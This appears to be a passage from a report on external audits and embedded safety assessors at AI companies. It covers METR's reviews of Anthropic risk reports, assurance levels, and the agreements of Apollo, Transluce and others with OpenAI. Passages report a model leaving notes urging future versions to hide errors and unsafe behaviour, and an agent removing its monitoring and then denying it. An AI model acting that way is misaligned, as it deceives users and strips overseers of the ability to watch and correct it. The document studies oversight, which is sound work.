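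Wang's case raises a different problem because, on her account, the company failed to limit her access, while she met her own duty to report a departure from the rules. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the executive's email, and that it did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told nobody what was in it and reported the incident at once. OpenAI has said that the access itself was not a problem, which leaves it unclear what was. An email log could record how often she opened the account, but not her reasons.

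The researchers may have broken a handling rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly because they were troublesome. One way to test this is to check how the company treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened messages not meant for them. In his letter, Casar asked what the three shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. He also asked whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

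Under SB 53, Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive might count as protected reports if he reasonably believed he was describing a specific and substantial danger. A proposal about designs that companies might adopt in future fits that wording less easily. The law's list of recipients does not include METR or Greenblatt, so OpenAI's permission would matter more than the statute for conversations with them.

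Korbak reports that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight. It has not withdrawn entirely, since it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November.

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic did something like this in October when it agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Such a rule makes clear what staff may share, but it would not have made Balesni's case easy. His proposal was about which architectures companies should avoid, so someone would still have had to decide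 whether the version he shared revealed anything about OpenAI's own designs.

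## External audits and the levels of confidence they give

An external audit gives outsiders an agreed right to see a company's records, so they depend less on what its employees feel free to tell them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe how such audits could work for AI developers and propose a scale for the confidence the audits provide. In January 2026 they did not think this kind of auditing was an established practice yet, but they counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examples at the lowest level of their scale.

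### From contract to follow-up

Suppose a company claims that its classifier against biological weapons screens all outside use of its models. The auditor and the company first agree on what the auditor will examine (the scope) and what counts as a pass (the criteria). The scope might be every platform through which outsiders reached the models between January and June. The criterion might be that the classifier read at least 99.9% of requests on each platform in each month. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their tests in advance, so that nobody can change the criteria to fit the results, but also to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

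An auditor cannot check every claim, and the easiest one to check may not matter much. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about part of a company can mislead people about the whole:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier internal or custom version goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or setting after the test, so the finding describes a system that no longer runs.
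- Each component is safe alone but the combination is not, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with the same task as an agent working in many small steps.
- The public product is well protected, but the servers that hold the weights are not.

In the classifier example, the auditor would therefore ask for a list of all platforms before choosing any to test, then request traffic counts, the classifier's log and change records, and interviews with the staff who run the classifier. If the company refuses without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

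The auditor's tests include comparing the log with the traffic, repeating some of the company's own tests and sending new dangerous requests. The auditor also has to confirm that the tested system is the one customers use. The company should not keep the auditor's test questions or train on them, since a model trained on them may pass without being safer. Auditors can put a unique string of characters in their material and later check whether a model has learned it. METR put one in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

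The company then reads a draft to correct errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. Its objections go into the record, and an arbitrator can settle disputes that the company and the auditor cannot. The final opinion should state the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of confidence, the reasoning and any reservations. A finding such as "We found no unread requests on three of the five platforms, and the company denied us access to the other two" is much more useful than "the classifier works".

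Afterwards, the auditor checks the repairs and watches for changes that undermine the opinion. If the company opens a sixth platform in July, the opinion doesn't cover it. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year and again after releases and incidents, and using software to monitor settings that change daily.

### Four levels of assurance

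Brundage and colleagues call their scale AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level adds to the access of the one below.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the audit should reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
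| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; months | A partial view of the models' internals; full safety cases; samples of logs; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of tests in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All company activities; several years | Model weights, training data and internal messages about safety; power to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
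| AAL-4, very high | All activities, including hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, whether those findings are good or bad. In an AAL-3 audit, auditors could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

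Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As an illustration, they would count a company as one of the most advanced if, in the past year, it had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

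They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low for audits that involve reading agents' logs. When METR studied the Hugging Face attack, the computing credits alone came to about $400,000.

Higher levels rely on weaker assumptions about honesty. AAL-1 auditors largely accept the company's formal statements, so they can find mistakes but would probably miss fraud. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who expects cheating, such as a rival government that has signed an agreement on AI.

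The scale also assumes that auditors have the skill to use the access they get. An unskilled team with access to the model's weights may notice less than a skilled team that can only query the model. Brundage and colleagues would require accredited organisations from AAL-2 upwards, but the level alone doesn't show how skilled the team was.

### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, Anthropic's policy requires one only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the research threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare a report heavily redacted, but the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its November 2026 determination was not based on any current model, so, read literally, the policy might not require a review of the next risk report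 if that report covers no model past the threshold.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board and, since version 3.2, with the Trust's approval. Reviewers need experience testing for dangerous capabilities and an understanding of how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

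The policy also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This is a loose test of financial independence, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could pass. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat it as a threat to independence when a single client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees.

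Reviewers receive the risk report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Different reviewers may take different sections, as long as someone reviews each one. They assess the report's information and reasoning, explain any disagreements and suggest ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements.

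The policy lets reviewers publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review, except for confidential details such as a model's architecture, size or cost. Actual reviews have had stricter terms. For its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. METR was free to tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, but the review of the August report's section on misalignment was still subject to a veto.

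### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Although METR found the February report's argument about automated research inadequate, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very low.

Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had material from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the same model's potential for sabotage (METR, 2026), including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

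The survey was the main evidence, because most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Sixteen employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. As METR points out, someone who chose this answer might have meant anything from 0% to 50%. Asking more people the same question would not narrow that range. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

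Anthropic reported that none of the sixteen participating employees believed the model met the threshold. Five had first given a different answer, but Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR says Anthropic counted this missing response as a negative one. METR learned about the missing answer from its correspondence with Anthropic, so a reviewer with only the published report would not have found it.

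Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers also corrects errors in just one direction. If one employee in five had misread the question, about two of the eleven who gave the reassuring answer would have misread it too, and nobody followed up with them. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five who were contacted, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low estimates, since the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

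METR rated the reasoning behind each main claim separately from how much it agreed with the claim. The table gives four of the ratings from its updated review.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
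| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

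METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence, because people would probably notice if a model had automated a whole field of science. However, nobody has such evidence before a release, and the public never gets it for a model used only inside the company. A reviewer of a newer model would have to rely much more on the company's own argument, the part METR found inadequate.

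METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons or assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its confidential evidence out of the public report. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the knowledge of biology and cybersecurity to investigate it deeply.

The two sides exchanged drafts for several weeks. METR received the supplement on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and delivered both versions of the review on 27 April. Reviewing one section of one report took 52 days, while Anthropic's policy now allows 30 days for a whole review.

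A reviewer who works from a company's own report may also miss what the report leaves out. The February report overlooked the contractor platforms where the classifiers were off, and METR, which was reviewing the section on automated research, had no reason to look there. An assessor can instead choose the questions and build its own argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does this for the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

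### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at the industry group's member companies. It covers tests of models and their safeguards but not wider auditing. Assessors may confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests, examining its methods or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. They may instead test the same claim with different methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks.

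Outside experts who work as extra staff can improve a company's tests, but they don't independently check its claims. A company that mentions "external experts" in a system card should therefore state what they did. If the experts only wrote biology questions for the company's own test, readers still depend on the company for the result.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends assessments "where appropriate" and leaves their timing and depth to developers. This discretion can work well for a narrow technical claim. If a model scores just below the danger threshold on a test, repeating the test may be the most useful check an outsider can do, and it costs much less than auditing the company. Repeating a test has limits, though, because models give varying answers and companies may be unwilling to share the exact test conditions.

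Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors examine computing hardware, governance and internal use as well as the models. The wider scope matters for failures such as Anthropic's classifier gap, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

### Letting outsiders in without letting secrets out

Companies object that an auditor with deep access could leak secrets or become a target for spies. The concern is serious because an auditor's stolen password could expose the systems the audit is meant to protect.

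Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to match security measures to the access an assessor needs in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google, and drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. They list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the assessment.

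Hurel and colleagues' matrix compares these risks across six types of access, which range from sending queries to inspecting model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign responsibility to the developer, the assessor or both. Their severity ratings, which they call indicative, come from expert judgement, so they are a reasonable starting point for negotiations, but they don't measure how often leaks happen.

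Several of the principles they use would apply to the classifier audit. Under "least privilege", people get only the access their task requires. To check whether the classifier read every request, an auditor needs request identifiers and timestamps but not customers' conversations or the model's weights. Time limits would end the auditor's access when the work was done. A different specialist could test how well the classifier recognises dangerous text without seeing the traffic records.

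Sealed testing environments can protect both sides by preventing the auditor from taking the model and the company from seeing the auditor's questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for such tests, but only on small systems outside normal production. For now, deeper audits will probably depend on monitored laptops, supervised rooms and contracts with penalties.

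The extra risk from auditors also depends on who already has access. A few monitored auditors would add little to the number of people using Anthropic's models, though they might see more sensitive material than most users. Refusing them access also carries risk, because an attacker may exploit a weakness that an auditor could have reported.

### Too few auditors

Even a company that welcomes auditors may have trouble finding them. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Government institutes add some capacity, but Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years.

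METR's review gives a rough idea of how many teams would be needed. Suppose five companies each publish a risk report every four months, and each report has three sections that need review. That makes 45 sections a year. A team that reviews one section at a time and takes 52 days on each can finish seven a year, so the industry would need six or seven teams. That number seems achievable, but it covers only reviews of written arguments. AAL-2 audits would also require months of reproducing tests, reading logs and interviewing staff.

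Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, since many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who directly owns shares in a company from leading its audit, but would let them do limited technical work if they disclose the holding. They also suggest training academics, accrediting specialists in different fields, and having large audit firms hire small AI testing groups. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, but could end up signing work that nobody at the firm understands.

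Demand could also grow faster than the supply of competent auditors. If a law required AAL-2 audits of every frontier developer next year, some firms would probably sell shallow audits labeled AAL-2. A gradual increase in demand would reduce this risk but leave more models unaudited in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose regular public estimates of how much auditing the field can do at a given quality.

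### Audits that find nothing

Financial auditing gives many reasons to distrust a clean opinion. The American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had auditors but collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors promise much less.

How much a clean opinion should reassure a reader depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious gap in its safeguards. If the audit would find such a gap half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 11%:

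(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If there is a 20% chance that a company's controls have a gap, a clean result from an audit that would find the gap 95% of the time lowers that chance to about 1%. But if the company has hidden the gap and the auditor relies on its statements, the audit will almost certainly miss it, and the chance stays near 20%. A clean AAL-1 opinion could then do harm if a board relaxed other precautions because of it.

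Stating the assurance level helps, but auditors still have to show that they can find problems. One way is to give a second team the same access and compare the results. An oversight body could also plant a harmless fault, such as a test platform with no filter, and see whether the auditors notice. Auditors who hope for repeat business may hesitate to report bad news, which is one reason people still disagree about who should pay them.

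An audit that found many problems can also end in a clean published opinion, because companies often get a chance to fix them before publication. The fixes are good for safety, but the clean opinion hides how the company was doing before the audit. METR avoided this by publishing both versions of its February review. An auditor could do the same for controls by listing each fault, the date it was repaired and the test that confirmed the repair.

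## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

External auditors usually work with the records a company sends them and the tests it permits. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work in their offices, on company computers, with access to internal systems and staff. These embedded assessors can look for problems nobody thought to mention in a report. Anthropic compared them to the permanent inspectors that regulators keep in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors have legal powers, whereas the AI companies chose their assessors and negotiated the terms with them.

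### The September pledges

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, according to thezvi. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's promise that the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

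The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for placing outside assessors inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, often long before release. Many also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use, and an outsider who can only send the model questions cannot learn about those procedures.

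"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because a company's lawyers and engineers see very different things. METR, quoted by Mother Jones, gave a more useful version in October when it said that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture six days after the essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic wrote that many details were still open, and that nobody had settled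 what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is much more specific. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report reprinted as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

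Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR's terms are the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers missing from the contractors' platforms were meant to reduce those risks, so a veto on publication could matter more here than in most reviews. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights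 afterwards.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI had already tried embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring of internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site and that their OpenAI devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw the two groups found in its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

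In September OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a weak argument in a safety case, because disclosing that immediately is safe.

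On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, so their terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether this would be detectable | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
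| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Records and systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams use | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Staff they can talk to | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as with colleagues | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | People OpenAI approves |
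| Publication | Own reports, with no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo has far more time than METR had to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Six people working full time for four months would work about 500 days in total, compared with 18 for METR's team of three. Transluce's six weeks come to 30 working days minus holidays, more than the 20 that an evaluation often needs according to the AEF-1 standard.

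But Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo argued for embedding assessors on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in such models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, it would have to reproduce the problem in a released one before it could tell the public. OpenAI would still learn of the finding, because Transluce will give its unredacted results to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

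METR has a broader task at OpenAI than Transluce, at least on paper. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Its access will include versions of the model saved during training, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the alignment assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

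Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will monitor training runs, help to debug them and try to improve alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable for safety, but an assessor who helps to fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

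### Four claims about subversion

A statement such as "our models do not work against us" is too broad to check, so Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows it to whether models ever attempt to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms. A model might, for instance, switch off a monitor or tamper with the next model's training. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess a version of them.

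| Claim | Evidence to examine | Example of a finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, rewards, records of interventions | A model earned higher rewards by hiding its actions from a monitor |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | OpenAI's results and Apollo's own tests | A model disables its monitor during a test |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | One confirmed attempt |
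| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Written reasoning, monitoring systems | A model subverts a control while its written reasoning looks innocent |

Apollo can check each claim against different records, so one failed claim need not discredit the others. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To check the training claim, Apollo could examine whether the rewards had encouraged this behaviour.

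Whether the claim about internal use is true depends on what counts as an attempt. Of the two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October, one had misread an instruction, but the other removed monitoring and then denied it. If Apollo counts the second case as an attempt, the claim is already false for that model, but it could still be true if Apollo requires evidence that the agent was trying to escape oversight.

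This claim also depends on the one about detectable reasoning. Suppose OpenAI's monitors would catch 90% of attempts and have caught none. Two undetected attempts would be unlikely, since the chance of missing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the monitors would catch only 30%, finding none is consistent with as many as eight attempts at 95% confidence, because the chance of missing all eight is 0.7^8, or about 5.8%.

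Apollo's October essay requires that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the November agreement covers whether it would be "detectable". Reasoning can be detectable even when no monitor is running, and none was running in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Apollo could address this difference by reporting how much of the models' internal use the monitors read.

Even if the four claims were well supported, they would cover only the models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create security risks or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

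### What employees may tell an assessor

Before Apollo publishes something OpenAI's staff have told it, it must either establish the fact independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor failed to cover a training run in August, Apollo can search the monitoring records and publish any gap it finds. If the records are missing or Apollo can't access them, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. This keeps an engineer's faulty memory from misleading readers, and it makes OpenAI responsible for the statement. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety statements is a reason to take that responsibility seriously.

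A refusal is hard to interpret, however. Suppose Apollo thinks it equally likely that the engineer is right or wrong. If there was a gap, OpenAI attests to it 60% of the time. If there was none, OpenAI has to refuse, because the statement would be false. A refusal therefore lowers the chance that there was a gap:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

Apollo would learn more by asking OpenAI to attest to whichever version is true: that the monitor missed the run, or that it covered it. If there was no gap, the company should usually be willing to say so, perhaps 90% of the time. Refusing both versions would then raise the chance of a gap to 80%:

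(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

Apollo could also publish how many attestations it requested and how many it received, since one refusal in 20 requests suggests ordinary caution, while 15 suggest that the company is withholding a lot.

Apollo first has to hear about the problem, and the rules on interviews make this less likely. NPR reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who approaches them. If ten people in a company of 1,000 knew about a failure, and the company approved 30 people at random for interviews, the chance that at least one of the 30 knew would be about 26%. The chance would be much higher if the company chose people who work on the topic, and lower if it chose people to avoid trouble. Assessors can ask to talk to others, but they need some idea of whom to ask for.

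An employee with bad news has further reasons to keep quiet. Employees who go through the company lose any anonymity, and California's SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the people who can receive a protected report. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier, including METR's main technical contact.

### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best early evidence of how such terms work in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

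That reason is plausible, since evidence that a particular method doubled the pace of research would interest a competitor as much as a safety assessor. But redacting such evidence means that readers still have to trust someone else's judgement of it, now METR's rather than Anthropic's. METR is more credible because it doesn't sell the models. However, it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

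METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR states that this table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions.

According to METR's report, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, a broader right than the narrowly defined redactions Reuters described in October. The assessment may have started under older terms. Until METR and Anthropic explain the difference, the terms stated in the report deserve more weight.

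Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in its investor filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Investors could read METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

### Settling disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what happens if Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. All of these people belong to OpenAI or its foundation, so the procedure lacks the outside arbitrator that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

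Transluce's strongest protection is that it will publicly report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also disclose whether redactions meaningfully limited those conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". A company that wants a favourable report therefore has some reason to grant more access. This protection works best when the assessor can describe the missing evidence precisely.

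### Who pays and who chooses

Reuters reports that experts worry about the assessors' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff members, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These are proper grounds for exclusion, but a company could misuse them to keep out a critic, so it would help if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI had rejected and on which grounds.

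Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. Working unpaid removes one incentive to please the company, but an assessor can also depend on a company for access, and Transluce hopes to return for a more complete assessment in early 2027 and to embed people at AI developers more widely.

METR is in a similar position, since it needs continued access to both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also accepted computing credits from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack. Its published work is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. METR called the argument in Anthropic's February report inadequate and published a finding about altered transcripts that was awkward for OpenAI.

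Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic's business would probably not threaten it, but a consultancy that sells clients help with Claude would lose money if its own evaluators found Claude unsafe.

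Accenture could reduce this conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the Claude business, with their own budget and no bonuses linked to its sales. Anthropic could also give another assessor the same material and publish both assessors' results. The $1 billion promised by each company would pay for a lot of testing, but the money alone isn't evidence of independence.

OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire raises another kind of conflict of interest. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners might still hesitate to offend a company that could make another offer.

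Conflicts can also arise when assessors change jobs. Reuters reports that AI companies worry embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which presumably require assessors to wait before taking certain jobs. They also protect the public if they stop assessors from negotiating for a job at the company under review.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's answer

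Critics of OpenAI's agreements mostly object that they fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, which would be especially useful for finding out what people knew before an incident. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, several teams saw warning signs that never reached the people in charge. An assessor reading those teams' channels might have connected the signs.

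Mother Jones argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Different terms are not necessarily a bad sign, because someone studying training rewards needs different records from someone reviewing a set of tests. The objection to OpenAI's final say is stronger, although the assessors' right to report refusals partly addresses it.

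OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

These points defend the agreements as a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept the pledge. Altman's standard was access like an employee's, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to that. Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed a month earlier, comes much closer, though it also excludes model architecture. OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi finds it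 plausible that the agreements meet the accord, but he reads OpenAI's silence about Altman's promise as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. He still welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign.

### A lighter arrangement with Google and Meta

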